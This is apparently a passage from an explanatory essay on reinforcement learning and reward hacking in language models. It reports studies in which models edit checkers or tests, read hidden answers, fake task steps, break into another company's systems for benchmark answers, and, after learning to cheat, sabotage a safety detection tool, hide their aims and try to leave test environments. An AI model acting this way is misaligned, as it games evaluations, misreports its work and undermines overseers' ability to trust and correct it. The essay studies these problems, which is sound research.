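Neth suggests a looser rule, which is to stop when things get worse, build a better proxy and start again. Following it requires only a sense of whether things are getting better or worse. He compares it to the "early stopping" that Karwowski and colleagues proposed in 2024 for reinforcement learning. The rule suits a gradual decline like the one in Gao's curve, but it works less well if the true score drops as soon as training starts or falls as suddenly as it did in the traffic test.

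The gold model is also a simplification. The experiment measures the gap between a reward model and the choices it learned from, but real people's choices can differ from what they want, as when people approved a robot hand that only seemed to grasp an object. Gao and colleagues add that their language models were not capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and that the curves might not hold for models that are.

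### When stronger programs do better

"Stronger optimisation" can mean more training on the same score, a larger program or both, and the evidence is clearer about the effect of more training. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the rise and fall also appears in methods that train a model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. MiniMax saw the gap between score and goal widen in practice when it trained its model to write proofs.

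The evidence on whether larger models over-optimise more is mixed. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) contrasts the results on sudden drops with two findings from language models. Gao and colleagues compared models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that their true scores peaked at almost the same distance from the starting model. Later work on direct training found that a model with 6.9 billion parameters over-optimised less than one with 1 billion.

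These results may not conflict. In the traffic test, the score was a fixed formula, so a larger network could only become better at exploiting it. A larger language model starts out better at the task and has less to gain from the reward model. In direct training, one model learns both to judge answers and to write them, so making it larger may improve the scoring as well as the writing. Two model sizes are too few to settle the question.

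*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, for its mathematical model, that a capable enough program maximising a proxy will cause a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true score. It also proves what it calls Goldilocks' Law, which says that however little information a designer can supply, some proxy will lead to better results than the present, provided that the program's capabilities are limited enough. The proof does not give the designer a way to find that proxy or to tell in advance how much capability is too much.

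## From games to language models: tasks with automatic checks

A developer can train a language model much as DeepMind trained its game-playing programs, as long as software can check the answers. The question corresponds to the position in a game, the model's answer to the play, and the checker's result to the score. For a math problem, the checker can compare the final number with the stored correct answer. For a programming task, it can run the code against a set of tests. Unlike AlphaZero, which started from random play, the model has already learned to predict text from an enormous amount of human writing.

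### One question, four answers

Suppose the question is 17 × 24, which equals 408. A language model picks each word at random according to probabilities it calculates, so it can answer the same question differently each time. The developer collects four answers: 408, 398, 418 and 384. The checker scores them 1, 0, 0 and 0, an average of 0.25. The right answer's score is 0.75 above the average, and each wrong answer's score is 0.25 below.

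Training changes the model's adjustable numbers, θ, by

Δθ = η × [sum over the answers of (r − r̄) × ∇log π(y)]

Here r is the score of answer y, r̄ is the average score, and η sets the step size. The gradient ∇log π(y) is the direction of change that raises the probability of y fastest. The update makes an answer more likely if it scored above average and less likely if it scored below.

Suppose a tiny model gives only these four answers, each 25% of the time. It has one adjustable number per answer, and an answer's probability is proportional to e raised to that number. With η = 0.4, the number for 408 rises by 0.3 and the other three fall by 0.1. The probability of 408 rises to about 33%, and each wrong answer drops to about 22%. In a real model, the answers share billions of adjustable numbers, so a change that favours one good answer also affects how the model handles other questions.

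The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced GRPO, a widely used version of this method, in 2024. GRPO also divides each answer's difference from the average score by the spread of the scores, and it limits how much a single update can change the model.

If all four answers are right, or all four are wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. This happens one time in eight if the model answers correctly half the time, and about 81% of the time if it answers correctly 95% of the time. Developers therefore have to keep finding harder questions as the model improves, much as AlphaProof's scheduler gave low priority to statements the program always proved.

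The checker also tests only the result. An answer containing two mistakes that cancel out still scores 1, and training makes both mistakes slightly more likely. In an October 2025 interview, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, compared this to sucking supervision through a straw, since a long piece of work yields only one small piece of information. Bad reasoning usually leads to wrong answers, so the errors tend to average out, but only over many questions.

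### What came from game research

The original AlphaGo first imitated human players and then improved by winning and losing games. Language models go through the same two stages. The update formula wasn't designed for games. Ronald Williams published the basic version in 1992, before AlphaGo existed.

Much of the AlphaZero loop is missing, however. A model answering a mathematics question has no opponent, and this kind of training usually involves neither tree search nor a separate network that estimates the value of a half-finished answer. DeepSeek published its method in January 2025 with a model called R1. One version, R1-Zero, went straight from predicting text to reinforcement learning, scored by simple rules that checked its answers and their format. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to over 70%. The team had tried a tree search inspired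 by AlphaGo and AlphaZero but gave it up, partly because a language model chooses among tens of thousands of word fragments at every step, compared with a few hundred legal moves in Go. The team also found it hard to train a network to judge unfinished answers.

Hassabis, of Google DeepMind, wrote in March 2026 that the latest versions of Gemini use some of the techniques developed for AlphaGo and AlphaZero. He also wrote that Gemini's Deep Think mode reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad with "an approach inspired by AlphaGo". His colleague Kohli adds that Deep Think uses some findings from AlphaProof.

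Both men are Google executives, and neither names the techniques. The Olympiad's own graders confirmed Deep Think's score, which is independent evidence that it solved the problems but not of how it learned to. AlphaProof's team published its whole training loop, but AlphaProof is a separate system. DeepSeek's published results show that reinforcement learning on checkable answers works without AlphaZero's search, but not whether Google's models also use some form of search.

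### Practice offices

A mathematics problem has a short answer, but most office work takes many steps and produces a changed document, a sent email or an updated spreadsheet. To train a model on such work, companies build environments that imitate a workplace, with software, files and messages from colleagues, and write a checker for the finished work. A programming environment usually contains a copy of a software project and tests that the repaired code must pass.

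*Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million* (Shao, 2026) describes a task from one such company, Halluminate, which specialises in finance. The model has to mark up a contract for a company takeover using 160 files, 21 emails and four sets of meeting notes. The terms of the deal change along the way, so the model has to find the latest instructions and apply them without altering clauses that should stay the same. In August 2026 Halluminate tested seven leading models on 88 such tasks, written and reviewed by working deal-makers. The best average score was 51%. Models left out required changes, used the wrong method of analysis or relied on outdated information. The company builds training environments around weaknesses like these.

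Halluminate's chief executive told Shao that four of the top five closed-source American AI labs are paying customers, and that annualised revenue is in the mid-eight figures, or roughly $50 million. He estimates that the environments must become twice as complex every six to eight months to stay useful for training. The example of the four answers suggests that this is because a model that nearly always succeeds gets the same score on nearly all its attempts.

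Other companies are growing quickly too. By February, according to Shao, almost half of the new projects at Scale AI, a large supplier of training data, included such environments. Deeptune raised $43 million in March to build simulated workplaces. Four months later, it agreed to sell itself to Mercor, which hires professionals to train and test AI models. PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026) reports that Mercor reached a valuation of $20 billion in November.

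The laboratories' spending on environments alone is harder to estimate. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, cite a September 2025 report by The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* estimates that Anthropic was spending only tens of millions of dollars a year with suppliers of coding and computer-use environments, and expects the laboratories' spending to grow three to five times into 2026. The two figures are compatible if the larger one was an ambition and included work done in-house. Wing had no obvious reason to make the market look small, since it has backed a company that builds environments, according to Dina (2026) in *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*.

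Much of the money pays for human judgement. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese-language article, relays figures from The Information that put Mercor's revenue at $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that build AI models. Mercor pays roughly two-thirds of its revenue to the lawyers, doctors and other experts it hires. These figures cover all its training data, not only environments, but they still show that automatic checking can need a lot of people, because someone who knows the job has to decide what the software should check.

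### Does playing games improve other reasoning?

If reinforcement learning teaches general habits of reasoning, a model might learn some of them from actual games, which take little compute to run and are easy to score. *SPIRAL* (2025) tested this by training a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to play simple two-player games against itself. One was Kuhn poker, in which each player puts in one chip and gets one card from a three-card deck before a single round of betting.

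Suppose a player holds the middle card and the opponent bets one more chip. Folding loses 1 chip. Calling wins 2 if the opponent holds the low card and loses 2 if the opponent holds the high one. If q is the probability that the opponent is bluffing with the low card, the average result of calling is 2q − 2(1 − q), or 4q − 2, which is better than folding when q is above one quarter. This reasoning uses case analysis and expected value, which are also useful in mathematics problems.

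After training, the model scored 8.6% higher on mathematics tests and 8.4% higher on general reasoning tests, though its training included no mathematics problems. It also did better than a version trained to imitate 25,000 expert games. The researchers found that self-play worked better than practice against a fixed opponent, because a model facing a fixed opponent learned to exploit that opponent's habits.

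*Play to Generalize* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that can read images, on simple arcade-style games such as Snake. The model improved on tests of mathematics with pictures and on university-level questions from several subjects, although its game training contained no worked solutions, equations or diagrams. *lmgame-Bench* (2025) found that training on a single game helped a model with other games and with some planning tasks outside games.

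These gains need to be interpreted with caution. *Spurious Rewards* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems but assigned scores at random. Accuracy on a standard test still rose by about 21 percentage points, compared with 29 when the scores were correct. Random scores often failed to improve models from other families. Some Qwen models evidently have mathematical ability that almost any reinforcement learning can bring out, perhaps by pushing them towards a way of writing they already handle well.

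The main experiments in *SPIRAL* and *Play to Generalize* also used Qwen models, so part of their gains could have the same cause. In *SPIRAL*, the versions trained by imitation or against fixed opponents also had extra training but gained less, which counts against this explanation but does not rule it out. A stronger test would train a second copy of the model on the same games with random results, and repeat the experiment on several unrelated models. If the copy with random results improved just as much, the games would not have taught the model anything about reasoning.

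### ARC-AGI-3, a game without instructions

Games also serve as tests. In ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small turn-based video games launched in March 2026, the player isn't told the rules or the goal and has to experiment to learn what each action does and what counts as winning. Each game still has a definite goal, so a program can be scored automatically.

The score depends on both finishing and the number of actions taken. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the organisers tested about 500 members of the public before the launch. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it.

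Scores rose very quickly. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 in July and 100% for GPT-6.2 in November. Figures from ARC Prize and from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, show that the result depends heavily on how the organisers run the test.

| Model | Standard set-up | Highest listed score |
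|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

In the standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The alternative uses each company's own software for long conversations, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses older material. OpenAI had argued over the summer that ARC Prize's settings understated an earlier model's abilities. The Decoder reports that François Chollet, who created the benchmark, accepted general-purpose settings that any customer can use but ruled out software built for the test. He acknowledged that allowing these settings makes companies harder to compare. The standard set-up is better for ranking models, but the alternative seems fairer for comparing them with people, who don't forget their reasoning between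 moves.

With its own software, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on this measure. The model condensed each game into a shorthand that recorded where objects were, how they interacted and the sequence of moves to make. In a separate trial where it could run code, it wrote a program to solve a maze, then added others to handle combat and moving guards. MuZero also built its own model of a game's rules, but it needed a huge number of plays to do so, whereas Astra did it during its first encounter with each game.

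The organisers don't consider this proof of human-level general intelligence, because the games are small, always respond the same way to the same action, and have fixed goals. According to Faisal, they plan to release a successor in early 2027 that tests whether a program can invent new ideas.

### Opponents, companions and a shared universe

A test with a maximum score stops being useful once models reach it, but a contest between models stays useful because the opponents improve too. In August 2025, Google and its data-science site Kaggle opened Game Arena, where language models play each other. In its first chess tournament, OpenAI's o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 in the final, 4–0. The models had to play without chess software, and some lost games because they kept proposing illegal moves. Google added poker and the bluffing game Werewolf in 2026. The rankings are an imperfect measure of skill,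 because a player can beat a champion and still lose to an amateur, as the program trained to attack the Go program KataGo did.

SIMA 2, the successor to Google DeepMind's instruction-following SIMA, plays commercial games such as *No Man's Sky* and *Valheim* with ordinary keyboard and mouse controls. It has no opponent and often no built-in score. It first learned from human play. In a new game, one Gemini model can then set it tasks while another scores its attempts, so it can practise without a person present. Because a language model does the scoring, the grading may be too lenient, as MiniMax found with proofs.

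Moufarek and Bolton suggest that agents like SIMA 2 could act as companions for players or test games during development, since they don't need access to a game's code. They also describe a research project in *EVE Online*, a space game in which thousands of people have shared one universe since 2003. Players trade, form alliances and fight wars, mostly for aims they choose themselves. A program would have to remember events and plan over months while dealing with other players who do the same. The game never ends, so the program's training can't rely on a final result.

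Google DeepMind and Fenris Creations, the maker of *EVE Online*, are starting with an offline copy of the game, away from human players. They plan to move next to *EVE Frontier*, a related game whose rules players can partly change. They would consider bringing AI agents into the live *EVE Online* only once the agents' abilities are mature.

### How much work can be scored?

Jason Wei, who worked on reasoning models at OpenAI, argued in his 2025 essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how easy the result is to check. He predicted that AI would solve every task that is both solvable and easy to check. In his account, a task is easy to check when people agree on what a good answer is, and when checking is fast, works on many answers at once, has little noise and can rank good answers as well as reject bad ones.

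Events since then have mostly supported him. The machine-checked proofs of 2026 met his conditions almost perfectly, and so did ARC-AGI-3. Faisal reports that the organisers of ARC-AGI-3 drew a similar lesson, that leading AI systems can work through open problems once someone has stated them formally. But the original claim is partly true by definition, because people tend to find out how easy a task is to check by trying to train on it.

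In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argue that models are running out of useful human data. They also argue that a person who grades a plan before it is tried can't reward a good idea they don't recognise as good. They want agents to learn instead from the results of their actions. For example, an assistant that helps someone get fitter could learn from the user's heart rate, sleep and daily steps.

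Such signals come from the world instead of a grader's opinion, but they are still proxy scores. For example, some blood-pressure drugs lower resting heart rate without improving fitness. Silver and Sutton propose adjusting the score based on whether the user reports being satisfied, which reintroduces human judgement, though later and in smaller amounts.

Critics doubt that this kind of training can reach the most important work. Barber and Denain quote Karpathy's view that models trained on checkable tasks spontaneously develop strategies that look like reasoning. But Çelebi (2025) reports in *AI labs invest in RL environments for autonomous agents* that Karpathy has also said he is "bearish on reinforcement learning specifically", while remaining optimistic about environments as places for a model to act. In the same article, Ross Taylor, a former research leader at Meta, warned that models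 in these environments are prone to reward hacking.

Halluminate's tasks suggest that the critics are only partly right. Experts can write a checker for whether a contract contains every agreed change, though it is expensive. Nobody can write a quick checker for whether buying the company was a good idea, because the answer may take years to appear and may depend on events no one controlled. A laboratory can train a model on the contract task thousands of times a day, so models are likely to get better at preparing deals much faster than at deciding which deals to make.

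Even a clear checker doesn't fully specify the task. Kohli reports that scientists who work with increasingly powerful AI agents have to describe their problems extremely precisely, because otherwise the agents tend to find a solution that breaks an assumption the scientists never wrote down.

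## When the program can reach its own score

A chess program can't change how its games are scored, because it doesn't control the environment that decides the winner. Language models that work as agents often lack this separation. They read and write files and run commands, and the tests used to grade their work may be among the files they can change. A model that can edit its tests can raise its score without doing the task or finding a weakness in the tests.

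*Score tampering* is a form of reward hacking in which the program changes the checker, the scoring record or the statement of the task. Some other reward hacking is like copying a friend's homework, while tampering is like altering the teacher's mark book, which doesn't require any answers. A better test can expose copying, but even a perfect test is useless if pupils can rewrite the marks, so the two problems need different fixes.

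Some cheating falls between the two. An agent that finds a test's answers and submits them has changed nothing, and the checker correctly accepts them. If the test was meant to show whether the agent could solve the problems, this is reward hacking but not tampering. Many measurements count both together, so a published rate of reward hacking can be much higher than the rate of tampering.

### Rules without a referee

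The philosopher Bernard Suits, in *The Grasshopper* (1978), described playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". The easiest way to get a golf ball into the hole is to carry it there. The rules forbid that, and golfers accept them because without them there would be no golf. In Suits's account, someone who breaks the rules to get the ball in the hole hasn't won the game.

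Reinforcement learning has no equivalent of this acceptance. Its updates depend on the score, so a rule affects training only if the environment makes the forbidden move impossible or takes off points for it. An instruction not to change the tests does neither. It may still influence a language model, which has learned from human writing and been trained to follow instructions, but that influence competes with whatever behavior earned points before.

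METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, tested how different instructions affected cheating by OpenAI's o3 (*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, 2025). It added the instructions to a programming task on which o3 often cheated, ran each version 20 times, and counted how often the model's first response included a plan to cheat. Rogero reports the results in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026).

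| Added instruction | Runs with a plan to cheat |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will help research on Alzheimer's disease, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

The differences are small. With 20 runs, a fall from 80% to 70% means the model planned to cheat in two fewer runs, which could easily be chance. The model seemed able to recognise the problem. After o3 planned to cheat on another task, METR asked it ten times whether the plan matched the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time.

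METR's human testers behaved more like Suits's golfer. They earned money for high scores, but METR knew of only one who had cheated in the way the models did. The testers had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, which METR occasionally saw. METR suggested that people might behave more like the models if they could cheat only by the cleverer methods.

Warning a model of a penalty might work better than making a request. In a small, one-week follow-up project published by BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, a participant found that o3 cheated in 10 of 10 runs on one of METR's tasks. Clearer instructions didn't help, but adding a warning that cheating would lead to disqualification cut the number to 3 of 10. Ten runs with one model are not much evidence, and the participant called the effect brittle.

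### An arithmetic game with two scores

Tampering is hard to study in large programming tasks because someone has to work out whether each high score is genuine. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using a puzzle whose answers are easy to verify. The player has to reach a target number by arithmetic, using each of the given numbers exactly once. With 2, 5 and 9 and a target of 47, one answer is 5 × 9 + 2.

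The model receives two files. One holds the puzzle, with a blank for the answer, and the other holds the checker. The model can change both, as coding agents often can. Each attempt then gets two scores:

- The *proxy score* is 1 if the checker, in whatever state the model leaves it, accepts the answer.
- The *true score* is 1 if the answer solves the original puzzle.

The researchers trained the models on the proxy score plus a small reward for correct formatting, and withheld the true score from the models. They counted an attempt as cheating if its proxy score was 1 and its true score was 0. An ordinary mathematics problem would give an exact true score but leave almost no room to cheat. Commercial coding environments offer many ways to cheat, but their true scores are expensive and partly a matter of judgement.

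Khalifa and colleagues first trained eight small open-weight models directly by reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to cheat, and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct ended up cheating on about 60% of puzzles. The other six got better at the arithmetic. All eight could have exploited the same gap, so an unprotected checker doesn't guarantee tampering. The six that didn't learn to cheat probably did it too rarely for training to reinforce it.

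In the next experiment, examples of cheating got into the training data by accident. Before reinforcement learning, developers often train a model to imitate answers written by a stronger one. The researchers collected about 16,000 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini and followed the common practice of keeping only those that passed the checker, which left 15,599. Nobody had asked o4-mini to cheat, but it sometimes did when it couldn't find a solution. About 1.2% of the remaining answers, or roughly 190, were cheats. The filter couldn't remove them because it used the same proxy score that they had exploited.

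Khalifa and colleagues trained the resistant models on these examples and then repeated the reinforcement learning. After the first stage the models still cheated on almost no puzzles, so a test then would have found little wrong. Cheating spread within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. In the final test, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated on 96.3% of puzzles when it always chose the most probable next word, and on 85% when it chose words at random according to their probabilities. Its true score fell as its proxy score rose, because it cheated instead of doing arithmetic it could already do.

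Llama 3.1-8B, however, hardly ever cheated even after seeing the contaminated examples, and the cheating rates of two smaller models stayed below 20%. To test whether the smaller models had seen too few cheats, the researchers gave three of them sets of 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheats. Llama 3.2-3B reached a cheating rate of about 80% with all three sets, but got there faster when there were more cheats. Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19% with the 5% set and around 50% with the others. How much the share of cheats matters therefore depends on the model.

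The Qwen2.5-7B model also seems to have learned a particular way of cheating from o4-mini's answers. It almost always changed the checker, while the Qwen2.5-3B model, trained with reinforcement learning alone, always changed the puzzle.

### From puzzles to ordinary programming

Khalifa and colleagues then gave the trained models problems from HumanEval, a standard set of programming exercises. The models saw up to three tests for each problem, and the researchers hid the rest. A separate AI model checked the programs that passed the visible tests and flagged those written only to reproduce the expected answers. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's cheating rate rose from 4% before any training to 41% afterwards, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's rose from 3% to 38%. Qwen3-8B's rate was 3% after the imitation stage and 17% after reinforcement learning.

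The models left the tests alone and wrote programs to fit them, so this isn't tampering. A tendency learned from changing the checker had carried over to exploiting it. The AI judge agreed fairly well with human reviewers. The percentages cover only programs that passed the visible tests. On LeetCode, a harder set of problems, the pattern was similar but the rates were lower.

The experiment covers open cheating within a single reply, in small models that can write to the checker. It can't show whether larger models would learn to cheat from so few examples, or whether they would do it gradually over a long task.

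### A second score the player can't see

Researchers at DeepMind used a hidden score in 2017, in a set of maze-like games called AI Safety Gridworlds. Each game in one group has a visible score, which the program receives, and a hidden score, which measures what the designer wanted. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, rewrote the games as text. They told the models which symbol on the grid was theirs and which moves they could make, but not the goal.

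The tomato-watering game comes closest to score tampering. The program earns points for every tomato that looks watered, and it can change its own view so that they all look watered. GPT-5-mini averaged 13.3 points on the visible score and 3.4 on the hidden one.

In the boat race, a boat earns visible points for crossing arrows in the right direction, and the hidden score measures its progress round the course. Reinforcement learning made the gap between the two scores much larger here. Çağatan and Zhao trained four sizes of Qwen2.5 model, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Before training, all four scored close to the minimum on both measures. Afterwards, the two larger ones averaged about 22 visible points and close to 0 hidden points. They stepped back and forth over one arrow, much as the bicycle in the shaping experiments rode in circles.

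Qwen3-235B-Thinking, an untrained model that completed laps, earned 24 visible points and 48 hidden ones. The visible score was nearly the same whether a model completed laps or made no progress around the course. The trained models found the nearby points immediately, and training reinforced collecting them before the models had tried a lap.

Nobody had told the models to complete laps, so Çağatan and Zhao tested whether this explained the problem, using another untrained model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct. Telling it the goal raised its hidden score from −9 to 22, still well short of the 48 that the Thinking model got without being told. They conclude that missing instructions are not the main cause. But the instruction closed more than half the gap between the two models' scores, so some of the apparent reward hacking in these games is probably a wrong guess about the goal.

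A high hidden score can also mislead. One game tests whether a program will avoid a square that may switch it off. Qwen3-235B-Thinking did very well, but its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the square for an object to collect.

### Opportunities planted on purpose

The gridworlds need a designer to write a hidden score for every game. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) used a more general method. The researchers placed imitation files beside each of 21 text games, including Wordle and the Tower of Hanoi, and some of the files offered a way to cheat. Because the researchers had planted every opportunity to cheat, software could record each time a program used one, without a person or another model judging.

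Each model played every game in several series of three. On average, the 12 models cheated in 17.2% of the series, from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. The rates varied widely with the type of opportunity to cheat.

| Opportunity | Average share of series in which models used it |
|---|---|
| A bug in the game's code | 34.8% |
| The opponent's private instructions, to read | 17.5% |
| The solution, in a hidden file | 12.7% |
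| The opponent's instructions, to change | 3.8% |

Only the last involves changing something outside the game, and Gemini 3.1 Pro accounts for most of it. It did this in 31.4% of series, while the other eleven models averaged about 1.3%. Most models were much more willing to use an available advantage than to interfere with the set-up. The figures for reading may be too high, because the software counted opening the solution file as cheating whether or not the model used what it found.

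Roth and colleagues found that harder games produced more cheating in most models. Explicitly forbidding it reduced the rate in all five models tested, a better result than METR got with o3, but the rate for the group never fell to zero. Telling a model that it would be replaced if it lost made little difference, though two models cheated less. In a separate test, three models played ten games of Wordle in a row and remembered the earlier games. Once a model had cheated, it almost always cheated again.

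### Sibling models

These experiments leave open whether reinforcement learning makes large models cheat more. The cleanest test would be to train two identical models, one with reinforcement learning and one without, but that is very expensive at full size. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) used the closest available substitute, two DeepSeek models built on the same base. After basic training, DeepSeek-V3 learned mostly from example answers, while R1-Zero skipped that stage and went straight to reinforcement learning.

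Thaman gave V3 and R1-Zero office-like tasks, such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up a program. All of the tasks could be done honestly, but shortcuts were available. V3 cheated 0.6% of the time and R1-Zero 13.9%. The gap was about the same size in each of the four kinds of task, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

Thaman acknowledges that the comparison can't isolate the cause, because the two models differ in all the training that came after their shared base. R1-Zero also missed the usual training in how to behave as an assistant, which may explain part of its cheating rate. Among the 13 models in the study, OpenAI's o3, which had heavy reinforcement training, cheated 11.8% of the time, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 never did. Reinforcement learning seems to raise the risk of cheating, but other training can apparently lower it.

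Thaman sorted the cheating into categories. The most common was skipping or faking steps in a longer task, at 31%, followed by using leaked information, at 24%. Tampering with the checker or its surroundings was less common than either overall, but it was the most common category for o3.

Thaman also made a harder version of each task, with more data, tighter limits and the same shortcuts. All 13 models cheated more on these. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 0% to 1.8%, o3 from 11.8% to 19.6% and R1-Zero from 13.9% to 22.3%. The increase for Sonnet is too small to mean much by itself, but the agreement among all the models is convincing. The pattern also fits what o4-mini did when it couldn't solve an arithmetic puzzle, and the effect of difficulty in the text games. A model's clean record on easy tasks is therefore weak evidence that it will behave honestly on hard ones.

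Models that show their reasoning wrote a justification for 72% of their cheating, often saying that the shortcut was efficient. Anyone who looked for cheating only in the reasoning would miss the other 28%.

### How common it was in 2026

Some of the best-known tests of AI agents offer no real protection against cheating. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) describes an April audit in which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built an agent to cheat on eight benchmarks. Without solving a single task, it scored about 100% on six of them, 98% on another and 73% on the last. A follow-up, *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), reports 219 flaws across ten benchmarks.

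Companies' published scores on these benchmarks may still be honest, because the audit shows only what a program designed to cheat could do. But a high score on an unprotected benchmark isn't enough to tell whether the model cheated, so someone has to look at how the model got it.

Rogero's September 2026 review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building superhuman AI, collects several groups' findings on cheating and other misconduct by AI models. METR reported that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of one programming test. Cursor, which makes coding software, used an AI model to review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at another test. The reviewing model classed 63% of the successes as cases where Opus 4.8 had looked up a known solution instead of working one out. Transluce, a research organisation,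 examined records of real coding sessions and classed nearly 2% of them as involving severe misconduct, such as flagrantly false claims of success.

Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* reports that in July 2026, agents OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to get the answers instead of solving the problems.

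The evidence Rogero collected is mixed on whether more capable models cheat more. Cursor found that they generally did, except among OpenAI's GPT models. ImpossibleBench, which gives models coding tests that can be passed only by cheating, showed the same trend except among Anthropic's Claude models. In SpecBench, a benchmark of long coding projects, the more capable models cheated less. METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested on its software tasks.

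Some of the disagreement may come from the choice of tasks. A more capable model is better at finding ways to cheat, but it also gets stuck less often, so a fixed set of tasks could hide its greater ability to cheat. Thaman's results suggest comparing models on tasks that are about equally hard for each of them, which none of these rankings does.

The most recent figures show wide differences between companies. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published results from 25 scenarios in which an agent could cheat. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, 0.8%, and the rate for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 was 4.1%. xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated 50.9% of the time and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places. They should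 not have done so well if cheating simply increased with ability.

Gray Swan's report, quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, sets a target cheating rate "very close to 0%" because agents get chances to cheat many times a day. With 20 chances a day, an agent would cheat about once every six days at a rate of 0.8%, a little less than once a day at 4.1%, and more than twelve times a day at 62.8%. Gray Swan used only a few scenarios, designed to offer a chance to cheat, so the rates don't measure how often such chances arise in practice.

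### Does cheating spread to other misconduct?

Cheating by a model mainly makes tests less accurate and its work worse. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), a paper by Anthropic researchers, reports signs that a model that learns to cheat may also do more serious things. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, the researchers took a model that had learned to predict text, gave it hints about ways to cheat, and then trained it by reinforcement learning in real programming environments. The model learned to cheat.

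The researchers tested it on things they had never trained it to do. It reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with imaginary criminals and pretended to follow safety rules while hiding other aims. When they asked it to help write code for their safety research, it produced a deliberately weakened tool for detecting misbehaviour. Standard training on human preferences improved its conduct in conversation, but it still misbehaved in programming tasks, so someone who had only chatted with it would have thought the problem was solved.

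One explanation is that the model learned something general about itself from the cheating. In human writing, people who cheat often lie as well, so training that makes a model more like a cheat may also make it more like a liar. When the training instructions were changed to allow cheating, the model still cheated, but its other misconduct fell greatly. This fits the explanation, because a model that has permission to cheat is no longer acting like someone who breaks the rules.

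The objection is that the setting was artificial, because the researchers had told the model how to cheat, which nobody does in ordinary training. Khalifa and colleagues weaken this objection a little, because their contaminated examples came from a model that cheated without hints. But they measured only cheating, not deception or sabotage.

Anthropic tested the objection more directly in 2026, after finding problems in its own training. In February it undid three days of training on one of its models after seeing signs of reward hacking. In April it stopped changing its training environments for about a month while it reviewed them, and found faults in more than 10%, including reward hacking, broken tasks and wrong settings. It then deliberately trained a model on 80 of its real environments in which cheating was possible, according to *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘*,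 a Japanese news report from ITmedia.

In simulations, the resulting model tried to leave its test environment, attack other systems and change its own score. Neither the same model before this training nor Anthropic's released models behaved as badly. Training in real environments can therefore produce serious misconduct without any hints about cheating. However, the researchers had concentrated the faulty environments. Normal training would mix them with many sound ones, and the experiment doesn't show how much harm that mixture does.

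Astral Codex Ten's newsletter article *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* discusses what appears to be the same experiment, by Qi and colleagues at Anthropic. It reports that, away from tests and scores, the model behaved about as well as an ordinary version of Claude. The model refused to help with a terrorist plot and refused to escape when someone urged it to. It went along with such requests only when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader clearly visible.

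The two Anthropic studies disagree about how far cheating spreads. In the earlier study, it led to deception and sabotage that went well beyond the score. In the later one, the misconduct stayed within tasks that the model took to be graded. One possible reason, which neither study tests, is that the earlier model had only learned to predict text before its training in cheating, so it may have had fewer established habits for the cheating to disturb.

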